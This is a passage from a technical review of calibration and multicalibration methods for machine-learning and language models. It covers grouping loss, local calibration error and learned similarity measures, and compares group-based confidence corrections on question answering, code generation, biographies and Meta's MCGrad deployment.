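Later tools also search for groups on which a model makes more errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes the goal as finding coherent groups with lower accuracy than the whole dataset, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by a set margin. *CB-SLICE* (2026) searches for failures and explains them in terms of readable concepts. An easy group on which a model is underconfident would not meet any of these definitions.

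### Splitting a score's error into three parts

Grouping loss captures errors in both directions. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, start from a known way of splitting the Brier score. Let $S$ be the model's confidence in an answer, $Q$ the true probability that the answer is right, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all answers with the same confidence. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

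Calibration loss is the error that a reliability diagram shows. Grouping loss is the variation in true probability among answers with the same confidence. Irreducible loss comes from outcomes that remain uncertain even to someone who knows the true probabilities.

The table applies this to the model that gives 80% confidence to everything, assuming that every answer about a capital has a 95% chance of being right and every citation a 65% chance.

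| Questions | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 capitals, 500 citations | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 900 capitals, 100 citations | 0.0880 | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.0655 |
| 100 capitals, 900 citations | 0.2320 | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.2095 |

On the even mix, giving each topic its own confidence lowers the Brier score by 0.0225, which is the grouping loss. On the other two mixes, ordinary recalibration can remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss, because it can't separate answers that share a score. If it also merges different scores, as isotonic regression often does, the grouping loss can rise.

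### Estimating grouping loss

Nobody can observe $Q$ for a single answer, but one can measure average accuracy in parts of the data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence.
2. Use half of the data to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules that splits each bin into regions with different accuracy. The rules use the network's internal representation of the input.
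3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half.
4. Compute how much accuracy varies between regions within each bin, and average over the bins.
5. Subtract the variation that luck would produce, and the variation that arises because a bin contains slightly different confidences.

If the answers in one bin are right 70% of the time and the tree splits them into two equal regions with 60% and 80% accuracy, the estimated grouping loss in that bin is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. This estimate is a lower bound, because probabilities can also vary within each region. A clearly positive estimate is evidence of hidden errors, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the tree used the wrong rules.

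The correction for luck matters in small regions. If 60 answers all have an 80% chance of being right and the tree splits them in half, random differences between the halves will typically produce an estimated grouping loss of 0.0027, though the real one is zero.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of everyday objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after isotonic regression had calibrated them overall. One was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. The same classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training, but showed no sign of it on five that it had. Testing a model only on data that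 resembles its training data may therefore miss errors that appear when people use it on other kinds of data.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to language models that write their own answers. They used facts from YAGO, a public database, to ask roughly 10,000 questions each about birth dates, company founders and composers. The table shows all their results for composers, before and after isotonic regression.

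| Model | Source of confidence | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Stated | 56.83 → 0.20 | 2.10 → 2.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated | 94.66 → 0.04 | 9.55 → 9.13 |
| LLaMA 7B | Agreement between answers | 25.56 → 0.16 | 4.67 → 8.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Agreement between answers | 3.84 → 0.18 | 0.95 → 1.14 |
| LLaMA 13B | Agreement between answers | 32.83 → 0.57 | 1.34 → 1.48 |
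| Mixtral 8x7B | Agreement between answers | 23.74 → 0.91 | 1.27 → 0.66 |

(The paper multiplies its scores by 100. It also appears to count each error twice, once for "right" and once for "wrong", since some of its Brier scores exceed 100.)

Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss but did little to reduce grouping loss, which rose in three of the six cases. The apparent drop for Mixtral must be an estimation error, because a correction based only on the score can't lower the true grouping loss. The small rise for Mistral, from 0.95 to 1.14, could also be an estimation error, but the rise for LLaMA 7B is larger and harder to explain that way.

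Chen and colleagues also compared groups they had named with groups found by a decision tree. The tree's groups varied more in accuracy at the same confidence, and some were underconfident, though none of the named groups were. Correcting confidence separately in eight of the tree's groups usually lowered the grouping loss, but gave no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

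### Averaging over similar inputs

Grouping loss gives one number for a whole dataset. To locate the errors, an analyst can estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy around each input. *Local Calibration* calls the size of this gap the local calibration error:

$$\text{LCE}(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,(c_i - y_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}\right|$$

The sum runs over answers in the same confidence bin as $x$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if not. The weight $k(x,x_i)$ is larger for inputs that are more similar to $x$.

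The paper used this measure on a standard image classifier. In the classifier's best-calibrated bin, average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but the average local error was 4.1 points, so regions of overconfidence and underconfidence had canceled out. Some of the 4.1 points may be noise, since chance alone would produce an error of about 3 points if each neighborhood effectively held 100 images at 80% confidence.

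Local errors also helped predict calibration errors in groups that weren't used to compute them. In four experiments with groups defined by attributes such as race or hair type, the worst local error had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.80 with the worst calibration error in any group, compared with −0.20 to 0.10 for ECE. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* proves part of the reason, which is that, apart from sampling noise, a high ECE implies poor local calibration, but local calibration can also be poor when ECE is low.

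The result depends on the width of the neighborhood and on how similarity is measured. When the neighborhood was so narrow that each image was compared only with itself, the worst local error was 100 points. To measure similarity, *Local Calibration* used the internal features of a different image classifier, compressed from 2,048 numbers to between 2 and 50. The tested model may not make the same mistakes on two photos that have similar features in that classifier.

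### Learning which inputs to compare

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar try to solve this by learning a measure of similarity from the calibration errors. Their method needs only the inputs, the confidence scores and the outcomes.

1. For each answer, compute the error $r_i = f_i - y_i$, where $f_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ the outcome. At 80% confidence, the error is −0.2 for a right answer and +0.8 for a wrong one. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)
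2. Take the language model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, and pass it through a small neural network $\phi$ that converts it into 128 numbers.
3. Estimate the local signed gap for an input $x$ as a weighted average of the errors on inputs that are close to $x$ according to those 128 numbers:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

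4. Train $\phi$ to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible, with a penalty for neighborhoods that are too small.
5. Use separate validation data to choose the width $\sigma$ and the strength of the penalty, picking the values that give the best Brier score after correction.
6. Estimate the gaps on new test inputs from the training answers, and label an input overconfident if its gap is above +5 points or underconfident if it is below −5.

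The even mix of capitals and citations shows why the fourth step needs a penalty. If $\phi$ mixes the two topics, the average gap in every neighborhood is zero, and so is the quantity in step 4. If $\phi$ separates the topics, the gaps are −15 and +15 points and the quantity is 0.0225, which equals the grouping loss. But if $\phi$ isolates every answer from the others, each gap is that answer's own error, and the quantity rises to 0.16, the whole Brier score. Without a penalty, training would reward memorizing which answers were right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure how many neighbors each input has by adding up the weights $K$ around it, and they penalize totals below 20.

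The estimated gaps can also correct the confidence scores. Simply subtracting the gap could push confidence below 0% or above 100%, so the method uses

$$\tilde f = \begin{cases} f - f\tanh(s\,|\hat\delta|) & \text{if overconfident} \\ f + (1-f)\tanh(s\,|\hat\delta|) & \text{if underconfident,}\end{cases}$$

where the analyst chooses one scale $s$ for the whole dataset. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so the result always stays in range.

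A single scale can't always fix both kinds of error. In the example, raising capitals from 80% to 95% covers three-quarters of the distance to 100%, while lowering citations from 80% to 65% covers less than a fifth of the distance to 0%. The scale with the best Brier score moves capitals only to 84% and citations to 62%. Subtraction would have corrected both exactly. In the paper's experiments, the correction still reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming calibration elsewhere.

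### Tests on simulated data

The method did well on the three simulated clusters whose errors had canceled out in the pooled reliability diagram. Answers with 50% confidence were right 73% of the time in one cluster and 27% in another. Although the method had no information about the clusters, its estimates of the gaps between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps on new cases.

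Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then made the gap vary as a smooth wave across the input space. Recovery remained good unless the wave was both weak and rapid. A neural network trained to predict each answer's error directly, without averaging over neighbors, failed on rapid waves even when they were strong. Choosing the settings without knowing the true gaps lowered the correlation by a median of 0.008, but by more than 0.4 for some of the weakest waves.

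The simulated inputs had only two dimensions. A language model's internal representation has thousands, and nobody knows the true gaps there. The simulations therefore show that the method can work, but not how well it works on real models.

### Twelve models and four datasets

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested 12 small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each model on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. Three of the datasets contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, which uses medical exam questions. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses and a record of which one a person preferred.

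For each pairing, they compared the calibration error over all the test items with the error in the overconfident or underconfident region, whichever was worse. They measured the error with a version of ECE that averages smoothly over similar confidences instead of using bins. In 18 pairings, the error in the worse region was at least 6 points higher than the error over all the items. The table counts these pairings from the paper's detailed results.

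| Dataset | Models with an excess of at least 6 points | Share of test items in the worse region |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 11% to 48% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 5% to 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 39% to 42% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.7% and 35% |

According to the paper's text, the worse region held 41% of test items on average in these 18 pairings, but the detailed results give an average of about 26%. Most of the regions are still far too large to be a few odd cases, though the smallest, for a Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, contains about eight questions.

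With the learned measure of similarity, the worse region had a higher error than the whole dataset in 80% of pairings, compared with 58% when the researchers averaged over the models' original representations. With the original representations, they mostly found general overconfidence.

In several model families, the estimated gaps varied more from input to input in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, with confidence becoming accurate in some areas but staying wrong in others. They did not test this explanation, and the pattern has exceptions. On HH-RLHF, the excess error rose from 8 to 10 to 13 points across three sizes of Qwen3, but for Llama models it fell from 11 points at 3 billion parameters to almost zero at 8 billion.

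The HH-RLHF results also need to be read differently, because "confidence" there is the probability that the first of two responses is the preferred one. Suppose a model gives the first response 90% when the true probability is 70%, and in another case 10% when the true probability is 30%. The method labels the first case overconfident and the second underconfident, but the model is too sure of its choice in both. Some of the regions labeled overconfident and underconfident in this dataset may therefore both reflect ordinary overconfidence.

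### Could the search find patterns in noise?

A method that looks for the regions with the largest errors will find some even in random data. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for six of the 48 pairings. The table shows how many points higher the error was in the worse region than overall.

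| Dataset | Model | Real outcomes | Shuffled outcomes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 14B | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 3B | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 0.0 |

In all six cases, the real figure is at least twice the shuffled one, which is good evidence that the patterns are not just noise. But for Qwen3 8B, shuffled data produced an excess above the 6-point threshold. Twelve of the 18 pairings that passed the threshold were not checked against shuffled data, and several passed only narrowly.

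The paper attributes the patterns in shuffled data to random fluctuations, but shuffling also creates a real pattern. It makes outcomes independent of confidence, so answers with high confidence look overconfident and answers with low confidence look underconfident, and the network can learn to separate them. The 6.3 points may partly reflect this pattern, which a simple split by confidence would also find. A more precise check would shuffle outcomes only among answers with similar confidence, which keeps the pooled reliability diagram intact and removes only the differences between inputs.

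Training runs from different random starting points gave similar results. Their estimated gaps had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98, and they agreed on the direction of the error for 79% to 91% of test items.

### Regions without names

The regions this method finds may have no meaning that a person can recognize. On MMLU-Pro, the learned representation of one Qwen3 model separated overconfident from underconfident questions, but each region contained a mixture of subjects. A developer could still use the estimated gaps to adjust confidence automatically, but without a description of the region, nobody can warn users which questions to be careful with or judge whether the pattern will hold for new kinds of questions. Slice Finder describes groups in terms anyone can understand, such as "people with doctorates", but it can only combine features that somebody has already recorded.

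The evidence also covers only base models, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose because their confidence scores spread over a wider range, making differences between inputs easier to see. Instruction tuning can change calibration considerably, as the experiments in many languages showed, so chatbots may be miscalibrated in different regions. The method also requires an outcome with two possible values, such as right or wrong, but a long answer can be partly right. Finally, it needs many marked answers. The datasets had between 12,000 and 193,000 items each, and the researchers used 80% of the items to learn the representation.

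## Correction experiments on model confidence

Correcting confidence within groups takes extra work and extra marked answers, whether the groups come from a list or an automated search. The raw confidence of language models is often so far off that almost any correction improves it, so a gain over raw confidence isn't evidence that the groups helped. A fair test compares the group-based correction with ordinary recalibration, which uses only the confidence score.

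### Groups for questions that have no columns

Records about people have columns such as age and sex, but a question to a chatbot is only text. Detommaso and colleagues built groups from text in two ways. The first is clustering:

1. A text encoder converts each question into an embedding.
2. A second program compresses the embedding to 20 numbers.
3. A statistical model sorts the questions into clusters, using the 20 numbers and the language model's confidence in its likeliest answer. A standard criterion sets the number of clusters by weighing fit against complexity.

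The second way, self-annotation, groups prompts by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, for example whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. Each "yes" places the prompt in a group. In the experiments, an open model called StableBeluga2 first generated 23 categories, such as "Algebra" and "Common Misconceptions", and the researchers then asked it which ones each question belonged to. People can understand these groups more easily than clusters, but every new question requires another call to the model, and the labels may be wrong.

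Detommaso and colleagues tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including MMLU and TriviaQA. They used 80% of each set for fitting and 20% for testing. In the main experiments, confidence was the probability a model gave to "True" over "False" when a prompt asked whether its answer was correct.

### Repairing the basic algorithm

The basic multicalibration algorithm, which shifts one cell at a time, did worse than ordinary recalibration on all six sets. Detommaso and colleagues blame overfitting, because a cell may hold only a few answers and its measured accuracy then depends on luck. They changed the algorithm in three ways. First, they used the larger cells described earlier, which hold all of a group's answers above or below a given confidence. Second, because a larger cell mixes different confidences, they replaced the single shift with a curve,

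$$f_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(a + b\,\text{logit}(f)\big),$$

where $\text{logit}(f) = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, $\sigma$ is its inverse, and $a$ and $b$ are the values that minimize the Brier score in the cell. They call this linear scaling. Third, they stopped the algorithm when the Brier score on separate validation answers no longer fell, or when the next cell was too small.

The table shows the Brier score averaged over the four models and six sets, with groups from clustering.

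| Method | Uses groups | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | No | 0.337 |
| Linear scaling of all answers together | No | 0.215 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.244 |
| Basic, with linear scaling only | Yes | 0.256 |
| Basic, with larger cells only | Yes | 0.214 |
| Multicalibration with all three changes | Yes | 0.212 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using larger cells. Linear scaling with small cells made the algorithm worse, because the answers in a small cell have almost the same confidence, so there is no slope to fit.

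Ordinary linear scaling, which uses no groups, achieved 98% of the total improvement over raw confidence. The improved multicalibration algorithm lowered the Brier score by only another 0.002. With two other kinds of confidence, the further reduction was between 0.001 and 0.003. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, every method except the basic algorithm scored 0.173. A constant confidence of 22%, the models' average accuracy there, gives the same score, so neither the confidence nor the clusters contained useful information.

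The Brier score can miss improvements within groups, so the researchers also measured calibration in 16 MMLU topics. They corrected confidence using topic labels from the language model but measured calibration using MMLU's own labels. The typical (root-mean-square) gap, averaged over topics, was 30 points for raw confidence, 16.5 after linear scaling without groups and 15.2 after the improved algorithm. In every topic, logistic regression with topic labels gave almost the same result as linear scaling without them, so the labels seem to have added little. The improved algorithm's small advantage may come from its more flexible curve.

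### Confidence in generated code

Groups helped much more in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025). The researchers had three open reasoning models write ten solutions to each of 5,714 programming problems and ran tests to see which solutions worked. The problems came from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (recent Python competition problems), MultiPL-E (simple problems translated into 18 languages) and McEval (problems in 40 languages). Their confidence score was the average token probability over the whole output, including the reasoning. They defined groups by the code's complexity, length and programming language.

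They measured results with the Brier skill score,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)},$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. The denominator is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to $a$, so zero means no better than that constant. In the example of capitals and citations, 95% and 65% confidence would have a skill score of 0.14.

The table averages results over the study's eight pairings of a model and a benchmark. Platt scaling is the same two-parameter curve as before, fitted to all answers. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin.

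| Method | Uses groups | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | No | −0.727 |
| Platt scaling | No | 0.147 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.155 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | −0.299 |
| Logistic regression with group terms | Yes | 0.153 |
| Linear regression with group terms | Yes | 0.355 |
| Improved multicalibration | Yes | 0.347 |

According to the abstract, multicalibration gained 1.03 over raw confidence and 0.37 over ordinary recalibration, but the averages in the table put these gains at 1.07 and 0.19. Even a gain of 0.19 more than doubles the skill of ordinary recalibration. The linear regression guarantees only multiaccuracy, but it does as well as the improved algorithm.

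On LiveCodeBench, grouping raised the skill score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 0.24 to 0.76, probably because it separated outputs with no code from the rest. Campos and colleagues note that this model failed mainly by producing no executable code, and that 91% of its solutions worked when it did produce some. If 30% of its outputs had no code, a rule that gave those outputs 0% confidence and the others 91% would have a skill score of 0.75. A group for very short code could supply that rule, and so could a simple check for missing code.

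The gain remained when the researchers left out outputs with no code. The skill score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, was then 0.42 with the improved multicalibration algorithm and 0.28 with histogram binning. Multicalibration was thus better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but its overall calibration was slightly worse, with an ECE of 6.9 points against 5.0.

Programming language was the most useful single grouping on McEval, and complexity was the least useful. The next table gives Qwen3-Coder's typical gap, in points, for some of these groups.

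| Group | Raw confidence | Platt scaling | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| High complexity | 51 | 22 | 8 |
| Python | 25 | 23 | 16 |
| C | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| Lua | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| Rust | 75 | 50 | 19 |

Ordinary recalibration left a typical gap of 50 points in Rust because it used one curve for all languages. The remaining gaps of 14 to 19 points may be partly noise, because McEval has only about 43 problems per language and ten solutions to the same problem are likely to succeed or fail together.

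The basic algorithm probably did poorly in this study because of the tolerance in its stopping rule, not because of overfitting. On MultiPL-E, gpt-oss-20B was right about 95% of the time, but its raw confidence was typically about 30 points off. The basic algorithm barely changed that, raising the skill score from −2.07 to −1.86. This version sets the tolerance to one divided by the number of bins. With 20 bins the tolerance is 0.05, so a group with half the answers can have a typical gap of 32 points between confidence and accuracy before the algorithm acts.

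### Biographies of 8,541 people

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found the same stopping rule too conservative and let the basic algorithm run for as long as it kept reducing the error. The algorithm then beat histogram binning in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Liu and Wu asked two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in real Google searches or in the Wikipedia pages that answer them. Another language model split each biography into separate claims and checked them. Liu and Wu then took attributes of each person, such as sex, from the public database Wikidata, and used single attributes and pairs of attributes to form 77 overlapping groups.

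The table shows the typical gap for Llama 2, averaged over ten random splits of the people. Confidence in a claim was the share of additional biographies of the same person that also contained it.

| Method | Uses groups | All claims (points) | Average group (points) | Worst group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | No | 57 | 58 | 65 |
| Histogram binning | No | 9.4 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
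| Platt scaling | No | 1.5 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 1.9 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression with group terms | Yes | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

In Liu and Wu's experiments, Platt scaling was almost perfectly calibrated overall but typically off by 24 percentage points in the worst group. They describe the worst group's error as 263 times the overall error, but that compares squared errors. In percentage points, it is 16 times as large. Adding group terms to the logistic regression cut the worst group's gap by two-thirds and lowered the Brier score over all claims from 0.152 to 0.143. Across the two models and three kinds of confidence, the Brier score was 0.007 to 0.014 lower than with Platt scaling, several times the gain that Detommaso and colleagues got from clusters.

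The study's automated fact-checking is a weakness. If the checker rejects true claims more often when they concern people with little written about them, the correction will be fitted to the checker's mistakes as well as the model's.

Liu and Wu also tried to guarantee that a set share of whole biographies, say 90%, contain no false claims. They used conformal prediction, which deletes the least certain claims until the shortened biographies reach that target. The ordinary version met the target across all people, but in some settings it missed by about 10 percentage points in the average group. Versions that used the groups came closer, though the improvement was smaller than for confidence in single claims. Liu and Wu suggest this may be because there were fewer examples, since each biography counts only once.

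### Counting with a miscalibrated model

Researchers also use models to estimate how common something is, such as the share of political texts that are populist. They usually measure the model's error rates on a labeled sample and use them to correct the estimate. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that this correction fails if the error rates change with the mix of inputs.

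Suppose 20% of texts are populist everywhere. A model never mislabels an ordinary text, but it detects 90% of populist speeches and only 50% of populist social-media posts. In a sample with known labels and equal numbers of speeches and posts, it detects 70% of populist texts, so the standard correction divides the share of texts it labels populist by 0.7. In a country where all the texts are posts, the model labels 10% of them populist, and the corrected estimate is 14% instead of the true 20%.

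A model calibrated separately on posts would give each unlabeled post an 11% chance of being populist, because 10 of every 90 unlabeled posts are. Averaging the probabilities gives $0.10 \times 100\% + 0.90 \times 11.1\% = 20\%$, which is correct. The same property kept confidence accurate at the library in the example of capitals and citations.

In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew as the population moved further from the marked sample, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two applications, one estimating employment across US states and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues stress that the marked data must cover the main features on which the populations might differ.

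### When ordinary recalibration is enough

The least favorable results for multicalibration come from *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on tables, images and text, with models ranging from simple decision trees to fine-tuned language models. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be nearly multicalibrated already. Multicalibration helped mainly with poorly calibrated models and with large vision and language models. Isotonic regression, which uses no groups, was often about as good as multicalibration algorithms, and improving multicalibration sometimes reduced predictive performance.

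The three language-model experiments only partly fit this pattern. Ordinary recalibration was nearly as good as multicalibration on the question sets of Detommaso and colleagues, but far worse on code and biographies. Grouping loss probably explains the difference. A Rust program and a Python program with the same average token probability have very different chances of working, while the clusters of exam questions apparently differed much less in accuracy at the same confidence.

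### Deployment at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest known use of multicalibration in a working system. Meta has applied the paper's method to hundreds of models that together make over a million predictions a second. These models predict yes-or-no outcomes inside Meta's products and are not chatbots reporting confidence in their answers.

Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. MCGrad therefore needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country.

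1. Train a set of small decision trees to correct the model's predictions. The trees can use the features and the model's own current prediction.
2. Add the correction and rescale the result by one constant.
3. Repeat with the new prediction, because correcting one region can disturb another.
4. Stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls. If even the first round doesn't help, keep the original model.

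Because the prediction is one of the tree's inputs, the tree can pick out, for example, users in one country whose predicted probability is above 80%. Such a group is a cell like those in the basic algorithm, but nobody had to define it in advance.

The best evidence comes from live experiments on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. Meta compared each model with a version that used MCGrad. On 24 of the 27, the MCGrad version did significantly better on the team's chosen measure and replaced the original. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks likely cases above unlikely ones, also improved on 24 of the 27. Platt scaling can't change a model's ranking, so the ranking gains must come from the features and not from a better overall calibration curve.

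On a second platform, MCGrad lowered ECE on 86% of 120 models, and by 54% on the median model. These models had not been recalibrated before, so an ordinary method might have achieved much of the same improvement. The median gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.3%, and ECE rose by at least 8% on a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues investigated a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to engineers' mistakes, such as test data from a different population than the training data.

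Tax and colleagues dispute two of the conclusions of Hansen and colleagues. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad outperformed isotonic regression on most measures and did not reduce predictive performance on any dataset. The basic algorithm did reduce it, lowering the average area under the precision-recall curve from 0.668 to 0.637. The trade-off between calibration and predictive performance therefore depends on the algorithm, and the two papers disagree less than they seem to. MCGrad's results also somewhat overstate its advantage, because the starting model was a logistic regression, and adding decision trees to such a simple model would improve its predictions even if it were already calibrated.

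### The cost in marked answers

MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by 93% on the largest dataset, which had 3.2 million people, but by only 4% and 3% on two of the smallest, which had 30,000 and 11,000. This comparison exaggerates the effect of dataset size, because the error measure reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, which grows with the amount of data. A small dataset can contain real errors that neither the measure nor the correction can detect.

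The experiments on language models used fewer examples. Liu and Wu fitted their corrections to about 6,800 biographies, each with many claims, and Campos and colleagues had 57,140 marked solutions per model. Both studies could mark answers automatically, but a hospital that needed doctors to judge each answer could not easily collect as many. The cubic growth proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* is a worst case. Fewer examples can be enough for regressions with group terms because they estimate one number per group instead of one for each combination of group and confidence level. With 77 groups and 20 confidence levels, they estimate about 80 numbers instead of 1,540.

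### Do the gains reach new groups?

A correction could work well on the groups used to fit it and still leave other groups miscalibrated. The experiments differ in how thoroughly they test for this.

| Experiment | Who chose the groups | Where the researchers measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues, clusters | A clustering program | All answers, and the same clusters |
| Detommaso and colleagues, topics | A language model | MMLU's own topic labels |
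| Campos and colleagues | The researchers | All answers, and the same groups |
| Liu and Wu | The researchers, from Wikidata | All claims, and the same 77 groups |
| Linder and colleagues | The researchers, through the choice of features | Populations with a different mix of inputs |
| Tax and colleagues | The algorithm, from a list of features | Named groups, and many other combinations of the features |

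All of these experiments used new answers for testing, but the code and biography studies, which show the largest gains for language models, tested the same groups they had corrected. Campos and colleagues also fitted corrections without the programming language groups. This would have been a stronger test if they had reported the gap within each language, but they reported the skill score over all answers. A correction based only on length and complexity could have left the gap in Rust almost unchanged.

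The clearest evidence comes from the 11 public datasets. Tax and colleagues gave two older methods fewer than 15 named groups per dataset and gave MCGrad only the features. They measured multicalibration error on the named groups and on a much larger set of groups formed by combining features.

| Method | Received the named groups | Error reduction, named groups | Error reduction, large collection |
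|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | No | 54% | 56% |
| An earlier method based on decision trees | Yes | 51% | 12% |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | No | 16% | 10% |

The gains from the two methods that relied on named groups mostly disappeared on the larger collection. MCGrad's gains carried over, but every test group was a combination of features it had already been given. The results give no reason to expect it to correct confidence for a group defined by a feature missing from the data.

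For text, the features would have to come from the language model itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes this approach with models that judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. It treats a judge's known biases as miscalibration within groups and corrects them in the model's internal representation. The paper proves that this limits any bias that can be recovered from the representation, and reports smaller biases and more accurate judgments on five datasets. Tax and colleagues say MCGrad could use embeddings of text or images, but have not tested this. They warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the relationship between features and outcomes changes after fitting.
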